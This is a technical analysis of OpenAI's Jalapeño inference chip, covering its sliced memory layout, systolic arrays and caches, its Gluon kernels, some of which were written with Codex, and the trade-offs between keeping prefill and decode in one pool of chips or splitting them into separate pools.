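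The next step could be to collect all of y and send it to every slice. Software can avoid this by cutting the next matrix, V, the other way. Instead of a band of rows, each slice stores the 128 columns of V that belong to the 128 numbers it has just computed. It can start at once, with no data from any other slice. The full result is then a sum of 64 partial results:

Vy = V₁y₁ + V₂y₂ + … + V₆₄y₆₄

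Here yₛ is the part of y in slice s, and Vₛ is the matching part of V. Each partial result is a list of 8,192 numbers, so the 64 lists take up about one megabyte at 16 bits per number. An all-reduce adds the lists together. Many models apply a simple function to each number in y between the two multiplications, and each slice can do this by itself.

The two matrices take up 71 megabytes, and none of that data leaves its slice. Only the input and the partial results cross the chip, and they amount to less than 2 percent as much data. But reading both matrices takes only 4.6 microseconds, so a one-microsecond exchange would lengthen the operation by more than a fifth. A model repeats such exchanges in every layer, which is why OpenAI built a separate low-latency network for these small messages.

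Prefill places different demands on the same network. For a prompt of 8,000 tokens, the input x becomes 8,000 lists totaling 131 megabytes, more than the weights. zartbot points out that bandwidth rather than delay limits messages of this size, and that they are easier to schedule. The chip can send one part while it computes the next. During decode, the chip has much less computation to overlap with an exchange.

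Attention can be split in a similar way, although the KV cache grows with every token. Suppose the software spreads the earlier tokens of a conversation over several slices. The current query q goes to all of them. Each slice s goes through its own tokens j and computes two sums:

Zₛ = Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d) and Nₛ = Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d) vⱼ

The attention output is then the sum of all the Nₛ divided by the sum of all the Zₛ, the same result as if one core had read the whole cache. Software also rescales the exponentials so that they don't overflow. With heads of size 128, each slice sends 129 numbers per head, no matter how many tokens it stores. OpenAI describes this kind of locality as a design goal, and software can place the KV cache explicitly to keep it local.

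### How a GPU handles the same data

On an Nvidia GPU (graphics processing unit), every core can reach all of the memory through a large shared cache called the L2. The hardware spreads neighboring addresses across all the memory channels, so even a carelessly written program usually keeps most of the channels busy. If several cores need the same data, one fetches it from the HBM and the others can read it from the cache.

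This convenience adds delay. Nvidia has split the L2 into two partitions since its Ampere generation of 2020, according to zartbot, and crossing from one to the other adds about 200 clock cycles on Hopper, the generation before Blackwell. Blackwell has four partitions on two dies, and the added delay is close to 400 cycles, or 0.2 microseconds at about 2 gigahertz. A model with 64 layers that produces 2,000 tokens per second has about 8 microseconds per layer, so ten such delays in a row would use up a quarter of that time. A GPU's memory is therefore not truly uniform either, although Nvidia hides the differences from the programmer and OpenAI exposes them.

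To compensate for slow memory, each GPU core keeps many groups of threads ready, so one group can run while another waits for data. This works well with large batches, but a small batch provides too few groups to keep the core busy during the waits.

According to zartbot, Jalapeño has no L2 cache, and Shan and colleagues similarly describe a minimal memory hierarchy. An L2 would help little during decode. If only one slice uses a given weight, no other core needs a shared copy, and an L2 could not hold the weights until the next token anyway. Omitting it also frees space on the die. Shan and colleagues credit the simpler memory system and on-chip network with large power savings over Nvidia's and Google's chips, but they give no figure.

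Nobody has published a test that isolates the effect of the slices. OpenAI's benchmarks time complete requests, and Jalapeño also has almost twice the memory bandwidth of a GB300, a different network and different software. A comparison with Rubin would remove much of the difference in memory. zartbot expects Rubin's shared memory system to deliver only 60 to 70 percent of its nominal 22 terabytes per second, or 13 to 15 terabytes per second. That is no more than Jalapeño's nominal bandwidth with two fewer memory stacks. But the estimate is a personal guess, and Jalapeño won't reach its full nominal bandwidth either.

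zartbot does not consider Nvidia's design a mistake. Shared memory made GPUs much easier to program for many kinds of work, which helped make Nvidia successful. OpenAI could give up that generality because inference is unusually regular. A model runs through the same layers in the same order for every token, so software knows long in advance which weights each core will need.

### Putting everything in the right place

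Jalapeño's software has to do the balancing that a GPU's hardware does automatically. All 64 slices have to finish before an exchange can complete, so the share of bandwidth the chip can use is at best

average load per slice / largest load on any slice

If one slice has 20 percent more to read than the average, the chip loses a sixth of its bandwidth while the other slices wait.

Poor placement can slow inference much more than that. In Kimi K2.5, one expert in one layer has about 44 million weights, or 23 megabytes in 4-bit form. Reading it would take 97 microseconds from a single slice but takes 1.5 microseconds from all 64 together. If each expert were stored whole in one slice, a token that uses eight experts would keep at most eight of the 64 slices busy. Spreading every expert over all the slices avoids this, but each slice then gets a strip only 32 numbers wide. The cores must multiply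 these narrow strips efficiently, and each added slice contributes another partial result to the exchange.

With a large batch, the operator might prefer to keep each expert whole, since different users' tokens will occupy most of the slices anyway. But a popular expert can then overload its slice, just as it can overload a chip in expert parallelism.

The KV cache is harder to place because its size changes. A prompt of 8,000 tokens in the 64-layer model from the first section needs about one gigabyte of cache. A single slice would take 4.4 milliseconds to read it for every new token, compared with 0.07 milliseconds for the whole chip. At 30,000 tokens, the cache would no longer fit in one slice, even if the slice held nothing else. So software has to spread the cache of a long conversation over many slices and keep distributing new tokens evenly as the answer grows. When a user leaves,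 the freed space may not be where the next user needs it.

Defects complicate placement further. OpenAI can disable faulty cores and channels, but each core slice has its own share of the memory. If a slice loses a core, it either runs more slowly than the others or needs a spare core of its own. If a whole slice fails, another must take over its memory or the package loses 3.4 GiB. OpenAI has not explained how it handles these cases.

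ServeTheHome reports that OpenAI relies on AI to search for good placements and schedules, which would be laborious for a person to find. Running a new model without this tuning therefore hurts performance more than it would on a GPU. The program may run correctly but leave most of the slices idle.

### What OpenAI's patents cover

OpenAI's best-known chip patent filing concerns packaging and does not describe this memory layout. An HBM stack normally has to sit within about 6 millimeters of the chip that uses it. Mujtaba explains in *OpenAI Patent Reveals Custom AI Chip With 20 HBM Stacks* that the filing proposes extending this distance to 16 millimeters with small pieces of active silicon called embedded logic bridges. Stacks could then sit behind other stacks, and one example surrounds a compute chiplet with 20 stacks.

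There may be two related patent filings. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's hilarious new patent diagrams have HBM stacked up like rice cakes* dates publication to 2 April 2026, while Asia Business Daily's *Will Memory Shortages Worsen?* gives a different patent title and reports that OpenAI filed on 9 April. The second date is probably also a publication date, because the US patent office normally keeps applications secret for 18 months. Both dates were Thursdays, when the office publishes applications. It grants patents on Tuesdays, so these were most likely pending applications.

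Jalapeño doesn't need such bridges, because all six of its stacks fit next to the compute die. The filings are better evidence about chips OpenAI may build later. At Jalapeño's pin speed, 20 stacks would supply 51 terabytes per second, more than three times Jalapeño's bandwidth. But according to ServeTheHome, OpenAI said at Hot Chips that its designs should make better use of the bandwidth they have instead of simply adding more.

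Citing OpenAI's patents, the semiconductor analysis firm TechInsights says in its commentary *OpenAI Jalapeño* (2026) that Jalapeño's multipliers hold weights in place while other data flows past them. TechInsights does not identify the patents, but Shan and colleagues, who visited OpenAI's laboratory, describe the multipliers in the same way.

No OpenAI patent on the core slices or the collective network has come to light, though one may exist. OpenAI finished the design in November 2025, and an application filed that month would normally remain secret until May 2027. For now, the public knows about the slices only from OpenAI's presentation and from the few outsiders it has shown the chip.

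## The cores and the programs written for them

Each Jalapeño core has a matrix engine, vector units and a scalar unit, grouped around its local memory. The matrix engine does nearly all the arithmetic. The vector units apply one operation to many 32-bit numbers at once, and the 64-bit scalar unit handles one number at a time. In an attention step, for example, the matrix engine can compare the query with the stored keys while the vector units compute exponentials and the scalar unit calculates the memory addresses of the next keys. Reaching all the memory in the package takes addresses longer than 32 bits, because a 32-bit address can distinguish only 4 GiB, slightly more than one slice holds. OpenAI has not published how many cores share a slice.

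The cores can also run programs unrelated to language models. OpenAI showed Shan and colleagues the chip running the 1993 video game Doom at 36 frames per second, along with a fluid simulation. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote the code for both. For a language model, speed depends mainly on how well the program keeps the matrix engine busy.

### Matrices that don't fit the grid

The matrix engine is a systolic array, a grid of multipliers through which data moves one step per clock tick. Jalapeño's array is weight-stationary, like those in Google's TPUs (tensor processing units), so the weights stay put. An activation enters at the left end of a row and moves right. Each multiplier on its way multiplies it by the local weight, adds the product to a running sum from the multiplier above, and passes the new sum down. Take a two-by-two grid with the weights 3 and 1 in the top row and 2 and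 4 in the bottom row. If the activations 5 and 6 enter the two rows, the columns deliver

5 × 3 + 6 × 2 = 27 and 5 × 1 + 6 × 4 = 29

A 256 × 256 grid uses each activation it reads for 256 multiplications and keeps each weight in place for all the tokens in the batch. A general-purpose core fetches its inputs again for every operation, according to the unsigned notes *Systolic Arrays*. Larger arrays therefore save more energy per multiplication, provided the matrix fills them.

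Often it doesn't. Software has to cut a matrix with K rows and N columns into tiles the size of the array, S × S, and fill up the tiles at the edges with zeros. The share of multipliers that hold a real weight is

K × N / (S² × ⌈K/S⌉ × ⌈N/S⌉)

where the brackets mean rounding up. A 320 × 320 matrix is slightly too big for a 256 × 256 array in both directions, so it needs four tiles, and 61 percent of the multipliers work on zeros. On a 64 × 64 array it fits exactly into 25 tiles.

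| Matrix held in the array | 256 × 256 array | 128 × 128 array | 64 × 64 array |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,192 × 8,192 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2,880 × 2,880 (in a GPT-OSS 120B expert) | 88% | 96% | 100% |
| 320 × 320 | 39% | 69% | 100% |
| 64 × 8,192 (keys of one GPT-OSS 120B head, 8,192 tokens) | 25% | 50% | 100% |

The last row is the most important, because every model has an attention step and attention heads are narrow. *designing AI chip hardware and software*, a set of notes on a 2026 design document by the engineer Bjarke Roune, gives the typical inner dimension as 16 to 128 in attention and more than 8,000 in the large weight matrices. Jalapeño's divided memory also creates shapes that leave part of an array unused. When a Kimi K2.5 expert is spread over all 64 slices, each strip is 32 wide, which fills an eighth of a 256-wide array and half of a 64-wide one.

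Several small arrays can also take in new weights faster than one large array. During decode for one user, an array uses each weight once before replacing it. If each array loads one row of weights per clock tick, a single 256 × 256 array loads 256 weights per tick, while sixteen 64 × 64 arrays, which together have the same number of multipliers, load 1,024. At 1.7 gigahertz, a slice's share of the HBM delivers about 266 four-bit weights per tick, so the single large array would fall slightly behind the memory even if every matrix fitted it perfectly.

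According to Shan and colleagues, Jalapeño supports smaller matrix dimensions than a TPU and avoids the sudden drops in speed that awkward matrix shapes cause on large arrays. They group Amazon's Trainium chips and those of the startup Etched with TPUs as large-array designs. They don't give Jalapeño's array dimensions, but its peak rate works out to 58,000 to 62,000 four-bit multiplications per slice per clock cycle. That is close to the 65,536 multipliers in one 256 × 256 array, four 128 × 128 arrays or sixteen 64 × 64 arrays. The match would be exact if the chip ran at 1.6 gigahertz, or at 1.7 gigahertz with 60 slices' worth of multipliers switched on. OpenAI has not confirmed either possibility.

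The sixteen 64 × 64 arrays need 1,024 activations per tick to stay busy, four times as many as the single large array, which requires more wiring and more reads. Roune would avoid choosing between large and small arrays by putting one huge array and several small attention cores on the same chip. MatX, another chip startup, is designing a large array that can split into small ones, according to *Chip design from the bottom up*, a digest of an interview with MatX's Reiner Pope. Both designs are meant to keep the large array's efficiency on big weight matrices, while Jalapeño presumably gives up some of that efficiency.

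OpenAI had a further reason to accept that loss if it wanted to run models that other companies designed for other chips. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel argues that DeepSeek shaped its experts to suit Nvidia's Hopper processors and that TPUs struggle with them as a result. The performance of an array that handles small shapes depends less on which chip a model was designed for.

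### A cache where other chips use a scratchpad

Most AI accelerators keep the array supplied from a scratchpad, a small fast memory that the program manages itself. The program uses a copying circuit, the DMA (direct memory access) engine, to fetch a block of data from the HBM, does other work during the copy, and then waits at a barrier until the copy is complete. Jalapeño's cores instead have an L1 cache, as ordinary processors do. The program only has to give an address, and the hardware keeps copies of recently used data close to the core. Nvidia's cores also have an L1 cache, but their fastest matrix programs use a scratchpad.

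OpenAI wanted to avoid the barriers. In the earlier example of one multiplication split over 64 slices, each slice reads a 557-kilobyte band of weights in 2.3 microseconds. If a scratchpad program reads the band in 16 blocks and loses 50 nanoseconds at each barrier, it loses 0.8 microseconds in total, a third of the reading time. In prefill of an 8,000-token prompt, the same band keeps the multipliers busy for about 80 microseconds, so the same loss is 1 percent. Accelerators with fixed waits are therefore less efficient on small batches than on large ones.

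Jalapeño's cores also execute instructions out of order. When an instruction's data is missing, the core starts any later instruction whose inputs have arrived, whereas an in-order core would stop and wait. It can therefore work on the eighth block while the seventh is still on its way. zartbot describes the core as superscalar, meaning that it can start several instructions in the same tick, and had urged Nvidia for years to add such a core to its GPUs. In zartbot's view, generating text for one user requires finishing a single chain of dependent steps as soon as possible, a problem that designers of ordinary processors have studied for thirty years.

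Tesla's Dojo, an earlier AI chip, combined the techniques differently. Its out-of-order cores have no cache, and DMA fills each core's 1.25 megabytes of working memory, according to Hackaday's *Tesla's Dojo Is An Interesting CPU Design* (2022). So the more unusual part of OpenAI's design is the cache. Roune, who led the software work for Google's TPUv3, expects the whole industry to move this way. According to *designing AI chip hardware and software*, Roune's ideal "AI CPU" devotes about 60 percent of its area to cache and 30 percent to systolic arrays. Jalapeño only partly matches that design because it has no L2 cache.

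Out-of-order execution cannot hide the whole delay of the HBM. Assuming local memory responds in 0.2 microseconds, a slice needs 750 outstanding requests of 64 bytes each, or 48 kilobytes, to use its full bandwidth. Even the largest ordinary processor cores track only several hundred instructions at a time, and many of those are not memory requests. The core therefore depends on prefetching, or requesting data well before the instruction that needs it.

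Prefetched data can arrive too late or too early. If it is late, the core waits, and so do the 63 other slices at the next exchange. If it is early, it can evict data the core still needs, or be evicted itself before the core uses it, and the chip then has to read the same bytes twice. Decode is limited by bandwidth, so rereading 5 percent of the weights slows it by about 5 percent. A scratchpad program avoids accidental evictions because data stays in the scratchpad until the program overwrites it. According to Pope's digest, scratchpads have fixed timing, while caches are faster on average but less predictable.

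It is unclear how much Jalapeño's prefetching relies on hardware prediction. TechInsights describes hardware prefetching that has to anticipate when the core will need data. Shan and colleagues give an example in which the program waits at a semaphore, a marker that blocks it until the prefetched data arrives. If most kernels work this way, the programmer decides what to fetch and when, and the design is closer to a scratchpad than the word "cache" suggests. According to both accounts, prefetching makes performance harder to predict, and OpenAI uses Codex to find good patterns for each matrix shape.

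OpenAI describes Jalapeño as a "clear, predictable programming target". That description fits the memory slices and the exchanges between them, which follow a plan that the program sets in advance, but it fits the caches less well.

### One program per core

A program that runs on an accelerator is called a kernel. OpenAI writes Jalapeño's kernels in Gluon, a language built on Triton, OpenAI's older language for programming GPUs. In Triton, the programmer describes what happens to a block of numbers, and the compiler decides how to spread the block over the hardware. Gluon leaves that decision to the programmer. Gluon also works on Nvidia GPUs, where it gives access to individual hardware instructions. An engineer can therefore use the same language on both chips but can't reuse finished kernels.

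Both languages run many copies of the same program, each on different data. On a GPU, a copy is a thread block, a group of threads that shares one core's local memory, and the hardware usually decides which core runs it. ServeTheHome reports that on Jalapeño, Gluon treats each physical core as one thread block. Shan and colleagues add that each copy stays on its core and works through the many tiles the programmer assigns to it, one after another.

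This assignment matters a great deal because the memory is divided. The programmer can give each tile to the core whose HBM slice already holds its weights, whereas a scheduler that gives tiles to whichever core is free would not account for where the weights are stored. The programmer also has to balance the load. If 64 programs share 100 equal tiles, 36 get two tiles and 28 get one, so the operation takes as long as it would with 128 tiles of that size. Dividing the same work into 128 smaller tiles would shorten the operation by more than a fifth, provided the smaller tiles still fill the systolic array.

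### Writing down where every number is

Gluon uses a layout to record where each number is stored. A layout is a rule that maps positions in a matrix to places in the hardware. For example, it might put the number at row 6, column 7 in the fifth register of a certain group of threads. On Jalapeño, an abstraction called TensorInfo contains the layouts. Shan and colleagues think TensorInfo probably uses Linear Layouts, a mathematical system that OpenAI invented and published.

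Linear Layouts treats both positions and places as strings of bits. Each bit of the place is the sum of certain bits of the position, where 1 + 1 = 0. A layout is then a matrix L of zeros and ones:

place = L × position

Suppose a 4 × 4 matrix is spread over four memory banks, each of which can deliver one number per tick. The obvious layout puts column c in bank c. Reading a row takes one tick, because its four numbers are in four different banks. Reading a column takes four ticks, because they are all in the same bank. A better layout adds the bits of the row number r to those of the column number c without carrying:

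bank = r ⊕ c

The number in row 2 (binary 10), column 3 (binary 11) goes to bank 1 (binary 01). The four numbers in any row are now in different banks, as are the four in any column, so reading a row or a column takes one tick. Programmers call this swizzling and have long worked out such patterns by hand.

The algebra also covers moving data between layouts. If A and B are invertible layouts of the same matrix, a number at place p under A belongs at place B × A⁻¹ × p under B. A compiler can work out this product, generate the moves and prove that every number ends up in the right place. On a chip with 64 slices, six bits of the place can identify the slice. If those bits change, the number has to move to another slice, so the layouts also show how much traffic a program will cause.

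The method uses strings of bits, so it can only directly handle sizes that are powers of two. GPT-OSS 120B's dimension of 2,880 is 45 × 64, so software has to pad it to 4,096 or treat it as 45 separate blocks of 64. A chip with a few disabled slices would cause a similar problem.

### A kernel that runs the whole loop

Normally the host processor starts a separate kernel for each operation or small group of operations, and each start takes time regardless of the operation's size. GPT-OSS 120B has 36 layers. If each layer needed ten kernels and each start took 2 microseconds, the starts alone would take 0.72 milliseconds per token, which is longer than the 0.69 milliseconds Jalapeño took for an entire token in its fastest result on this model. GPU software can record a series of starts and replay them as a group, which removes much of the delay, but each kernel still has to finish before a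 dependent one can begin its main work.

OpenAI combines all the operations in one kernel, which engineers call a megakernel, and runs it in a loop on the chip to produce successive tokens. Its engineers call this looping kernel the "gigakernel". TechInsights describes it as containing the whole inference loop and leaving little for the host to do. Because both layers are part of the same program, the kernel can also request the next layer's weights while the current layer waits for an exchange.

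The drawback is that every part of a very large program has to be correct. In a batch, some users' answers end while new requests arrive, and the running loop has to handle both. OpenAI's serving software, Teacup, manages requests, but the company has not described how they reach a kernel that never stops. An error in one operation could also stop the loop for every user in the batch.

OpenAI's engineers write these kernels almost like assembly language, the most detailed form of programming, and some run to about 3,000 lines. According to Shan and colleagues, automatic checks compare the kernels' results with correct ones, and a custom sanitizer checks the code for programming errors. OpenAI also built a simulator called chilisim, whose predicted speeds are within 5 percent of the real chip's. With it, engineers or an AI can discard slow versions of a kernel without using scarce laboratory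 hardware. If two versions differ in speed by only 2 or 3 percent, however, the simulator's predictions may rank them wrongly, and only a run on the chip can show which is faster. The first version of the chip, A0, recorded limited timing traces during such runs. The later version, B0, records much more, which should make late prefetches easier to find.

### The kernels that AI wrote

OpenAI's team used Codex with its GPT-Astra model to bring three open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) to high performance within two months. These were GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5, the models in the August tests. According to OpenAI, none of the three was part of the chip's original production plan.

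DeepSeek R1 is the most informative case. It uses multi-head latent attention (MLA), which stores a compressed version of the keys and values to keep the KV cache small. OpenAI had no MLA kernels of its own before this test. Shan and colleagues report that Codex wrote efficient ones without help from OpenAI's kernel engineers, although people had been closely involved in earlier kernels. They also confirmed that all three models scored about as well on Jalapeño as on Nvidia chips on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This rules out serious errors in the kernels but is a weak test for subtle ones, because the problems are short and easy for current models.

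Three models in two months is fast for a new chip, but the three are less varied than they seem. Like DeepSeek's models, Kimi K2.5 uses MLA and has much the same structure, so many of the DeepSeek kernels would have needed only adjusting. GPT-OSS is OpenAI's own design. A model with a new kind of layer would be a harder test.

OpenAI also compared AI-written kernels with those of its own experts. For selected attention and mixture-of-experts blocks of GPT-OSS, the AI versions ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster. The search started from kernels that already gave correct results, ServeTheHome reports, and OpenAI checked the faster ones on the chip. The whole model gains less. If the improved blocks take up a fraction f of the running time and become s times faster, the overall speedup is

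1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Assuming f is one half, the range of 1.5 to 1.8 becomes 1.2 to 1.29. OpenAI warns that its figures do not apply to the full model.

The comparison also depends on how good the human-written versions were. By August, engineers had worked with the physical chip for only about three months, so the AI may have beaten first attempts that the experts would have improved with more time. Shan and colleagues saw throughput at some response speeds more than double in under two weeks, which suggests that much of the early code ran far below what the chip could do.

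### Whether the software is ready

Shan and colleagues write that if Jalapeño succeeds, it will show that AI has made the industry's long search for easy programming models and universal compilers unnecessary. Chip designers could then build the fastest possible hardware, however difficult to program, and leave the tedious programming to an AI model. zartbot similarly argues that coding agents reduce the value of general-purpose hardware. If they are right, the change would threaten Nvidia in particular, because its CUDA programming platform and the large body of software written for it have long kept customers from switching.

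OpenAI's own choices count against the strongest version of this view. The company gave each core local data, made communication explicit and built on a language with a mathematical theory of layouts. It says this structure makes parallel programming tractable for AI. Programming Jalapeño involves more detail than a person would want to manage, but people put a good deal of design work into its programming model.

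Outside OpenAI, the case for better languages is stronger. Chris Lattner, a compiler engineer whose company Modular develops a language for accelerators, says on the podcast Signals and Threads that he wants programmers to deal with hardware details but still share and reuse the results across different chips, so that one vendor doesn't control everything. OpenAI can largely ignore this goal. It doesn't sell Jalapeño, so no outside programmers have to learn it, and it can run its own coding models at cost.

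TechInsights is more cautious and calls the maturity of the software a weak point. It offers no measurements, but OpenAI's own statements are consistent with that view. In August, OpenAI said that it was still "maturing the software" and that every new model family needs new kernels and its own optimizations. This work recurs with each family, even if AI has greatly reduced it.

Kernels are also only part of the software. The August tests used single requests with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. An AI agent returns to the same conversation dozens of times, so the serving software has to keep old KV caches, find the right one, move some to other memory and send each request to a chip that has the data it needs. Shan and colleagues call the software "already proven" elsewhere in their analysis, but they concede that the tests did not cover these tasks and that Jalapeño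 had no results on AgentX, their benchmark for agents. The evidence therefore supports Shan and colleagues on how quickly AI can write kernels, but it supports TechInsights on whether the complete system is ready for customers.

Nvidia's software for its newest hardware, Rubin, is also unfinished. Shan and colleagues infer that it is immature because Nvidia had not let them publish tests of it. This is weak evidence, since a company can have other reasons to hold back results. Peddie, in *OpenAI’s Jalapeño*, asks whether OpenAI can deploy its chip widely enough before Rubin's software catches up. AI could also shorten the time Nvidia needs, because Codex can write kernels for both Nvidia's chips and OpenAI's. The more easily it writes them for Nvidia's, the more Jalapeño's lead will have to come from its hardware.

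## One chip for every stage of a request

OpenAI designed Jalapeño chips to work as a single pool, in which any chip can handle any stage of a request. This surprised Shan and colleagues, because Nvidia and AMD systems benefit a good deal from running prefill and decode on separate groups of chips. According to SemiAnalysis, the leading AI companies, including OpenAI, already separate the two stages in production.

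OpenAI chose one kind of chip for both prefill and decode, and chose not to divide those chips into a separate pool for each stage. An operator can make that division in software and undo it later. There is a strong case for using identical chips, but the case for leaving them undivided depends on measurements that OpenAI has not published.

### How the two arrangements work

In a divided system, a router assigns each request to a prefill chip and a decode chip, or to a group of each if the model is large. The decode chip sets aside memory for the KV cache. The prefill chip processes the prompt and sends the finished cache over the network. The decode chip then adds the request to its batch and generates the answer.

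In a single pool, the same chips do all of this and the cache stays where it is, but the stages interfere with each other. The invented chip from the first section needs 1.6 seconds to prefill 8,000 tokens. If it did this all at once, every other user's answer would pause for that long. Serving software can split the prompt into chunks and run a decode step after each one. Chunks of 500 tokens shorten the pauses to 0.1 seconds, but the added decode steps make the new user wait longer for the first token. OpenAI has not described how Jalapeño's software handles this.

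### What separate pools gain

Dividing the chips into prefill and decode pools removes that compromise. Prefill chips can process long prompts without interrupting decoding, and decode chips can group many users' requests into large, steady batches. Each pool can also split the model differently. *Beyond the Buzz* (2025), a study by Nvidia, found that separate decode pools could use more tensor parallelism when users needed fast responses. The advantage was clearest at medium response speeds.

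vLLM, an open-source project for serving models, measured the gain from separating prefill and decode on identical hardware. According to Forkast, vLLM published the test in April 2026 and ran it on a single server with eight AMD GPUs, four for prefill and four for decode. The server received eight requests per second for the model Qwen3-235B, each with a 2,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer. daily.dev reports that separation multiplied goodput by 2.5 and eliminated excessive pauses between tokens.

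Goodput counts only the requests that meet the operator's limits on response time, so it can rise without the chips doing more work. If a server finishes ten requests per second but only four of them on time, finishing all ten on time multiplies goodput by 2.5. *From Inference Engine to Inference Control Plane* (2026) notes a warning in vLLM's documentation that separation does not inherently raise throughput. The direct benefit of separation is that the operator can control the wait for the first token and the pauses between later ones independently. This matters less to OpenAI, which, according to ServeTheHome, judges Jalapeño by the time to the last token. Uneven pauses between tokens have little effect on an agent that needs the complete answer before its next step.

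In September 2025, Nvidia reported that a system with separate pools produced nearly 1.5 times as many tokens per GPU on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, under strict response-time limits. However, that system was a rack of 72 connected GPUs and the baseline was an eight-GPU server, so some of the gain must come from the rack's larger fast network.

Other companies pair different chips. In July 2026, AMD and Cerebras, a maker of wafer-sized processors with very high memory bandwidth, announced a system that uses AMD's racks for prefill and Cerebras's processors for decode. SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras and AMD partner to build the world’s fastest disaggregated AI inference* (2026) repeats a claim of five times more tokens per second per watt than unspecified "existing solutions". *Disaggregating LLM Inference* (Nenni, 2026) describes a similar proposal from Intel and SambaNova,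 with GPUs for prefill and SambaNova's chips for decode.

### When the mix changes

The weakness of separate pools is that the right split between prefill and decode chips keeps changing. Suppose an operator has 100 specialized chips, 40 for prefill and 60 for decode, and each can do one unit of work. Another operator has a single pool of 100 chips that are 10 percent less efficient at each stage, so the pool can handle 90 units of any mix.

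Both operators receive 80 units of work. At first, 40 percent of it is prefill, and the first operator's pools are both 80 percent busy. Then programmers start work and paste in large files, and prefill rises to 55 percent, or 44 units, but the prefill pool can do only 40. After ten minutes it has a backlog of 2,400 chip-seconds, and a new request waits a minute before its prefill begins. 27 of the 60 decode chips are idle, because requests can reach them only through the prefill pool. The second operator's single pool is 89 percent busy before and after the shift, and its queue doesn't keep growing.

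The most work each system can sustain depends on the mix:

| Prefill's share of the work | Pools of 40 and 60 | Single pool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 80 | 90 |
| 33.3% | 90 | 90 |
| 40% | 100 | 90 |
| 44.4% | 90 | 90 |
| 55% | 73 | 90 |

The single pool does better when prefill makes up more than 44.4 percent of the work or less than 33.3 percent. The ratio of prefill to decode must rise by more than 20 percent or fall by more than 25 percent to reach those ranges. These limits are sensitive to the assumed loss of efficiency. If separate pools were 1.5 times as productive, as in Nvidia's result, the single pool could handle only 67 units and would do better only with prefill above 60 percent or below 10 percent.

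Real traffic often varies this much. In *Crossflow*, Meta engineers Xu, Ardestani and colleagues (2026) measured the ratio of new prompt tokens to output tokens minute by minute in a large fleet and found that it typically varied by about 20 percent in either direction. In a public record of agent traffic, the highest hourly ratio of a typical day was more than 24 times the lowest. The ratio followed only a weak daily pattern, so the time of day gave operators little help in predicting it.

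*FluidPD* (Ramesh, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested how such shifts affect a fixed split, using traffic recorded on Microsoft's Azure cloud. With five prefill workers and three decode workers, 98.6 percent of conversation requests met the response limits, but only 10.4 percent of coding requests did. With seven prefill workers and one decode worker, 8.0 percent of conversation requests and 94.0 percent of coding requests met them. *Prefill-Decode Aggregation or Disaggregation?* (2025) found that separating prefill from decode lengthened the wait for the first token in every configuration it tested, because only some of the chips could work on prompts.

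The mix also changes between generations of products. OpenAI began work on Jalapeño in 2024, when chat was the main use of language models. Agents now dominate the traffic, according to SemiAnalysis, and they send long prompts that are mostly text the system has already processed. A company that fixed its ratio of prefill chips to decode chips in 2024 would have had to foresee this change.

An operator with identical chips can correct a bad split between prefill and decode, but restarting a small cluster with a new split took 11 to 18 minutes in tests by Xu and colleagues. Their system, Crossflow, avoids the restart by running some prefill work on decode chips that have spare capacity. On Nvidia GB300 servers, it raised throughput by 16 to 17 percent on average over a fixed split. Ramesh and colleagues switch running workers between prefill and decode without reloading the model.

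These remedies work only if every chip is reasonably good at both stages. With dedicated hardware, changing the ratio takes months of moving racks and cables, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026). Even *SPAD* (2025), which proposes separate chips for prefill and decode, recommends keeping some ordinary GPUs in reserve to handle shifts in workload. This evidence supports OpenAI's decision to build one kind of chip, but it doesn't show that the chips should form one pool.

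OpenAI's fleet as a whole also mixes different chips. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company signed a multibillion-dollar contract for Cerebras chips in early 2026, and TechInsights expects OpenAI to keep using several vendors' hardware for different speeds and prices.

### The cost of moving a KV cache

OpenAI's second argument is that separate pools force the KV cache to cross the network. How much this costs depends on the model. DeepSeek R1 compresses its keys and values to 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers. At 8 bits per number, the cache takes up

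61 × 576 × 1 byte ≈ 35 kilobytes per token

or 3.5 gigabytes for a prompt of 100,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 405B doesn't compress them. It has 126 layers with 8 key-value heads of size 128, so the same prompt needs 25.8 gigabytes.

An ordinary network between GPU servers provides 50 gigabytes per second per GPU, according to SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*. Jalapeño's links are faster. If one chip sends the whole cache at full speed, the transfer takes:

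| Network | DeepSeek R1 (3.5 GB) | Llama 3.1 405B (25.8 GB) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPU servers, 50 GB/s | 70 ms | 516 ms |
| Jalapeño between racks, 200 GB/s | 18 ms | 129 ms |
| Jalapeño within a rack, 600 GB/s | 6 ms | 43 ms |

For a new prompt, the transfer adds little time. Prefilling 100,000 tokens with DeepSeek R1 takes about 32 quadrillion operations, most of them in attention. A single Jalapeño running at its peak 4-bit rate would need at least 2.4 seconds. On the slowest network in the table, the transfer adds 3 percent to that time, and the prefill chip can hide most of the delay by sending one layer's cache while it computes the next.

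The transfer takes longer relative to the prefill when agents make the requests. Each time an agent returns to a conversation, only the latest tool result or instruction is new. In the AgentX benchmark, a system with a perfect cache could reuse 99.2 percent of a typical prompt. For a 100,000-token prompt, that leaves 800 tokens to process, which could take as little as 0.03 seconds. Moving the full cache over the ordinary network would then take longer than the prefill.

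A standard divided system, with separate chips for prefill and decode, moves the cache between them. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) explains that prefill chips cannot reach the keys and values that decode chips have computed, so each new turn goes through both pools again. One remedy is to let decode chips process the later turns, which makes the system more like OpenAI's. Keeping the cache local therefore matters much more for multi-turn agents than for the single requests in OpenAI's published tests.

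### Where the draft model runs

Speculative decoding adds a third kind of work. In the scheme OpenAI showed at Hot Chips, the draft model runs seven times in quick succession before each check. Each guess depends on the one before, so drafting happens in very small steps where any delay matters. Checking is limited by memory bandwidth and, in mixture-of-experts models, sends bursts of data over the network. The amount of drafting and checking also varies with the text, because a draft model guesses predictable text more accurately.

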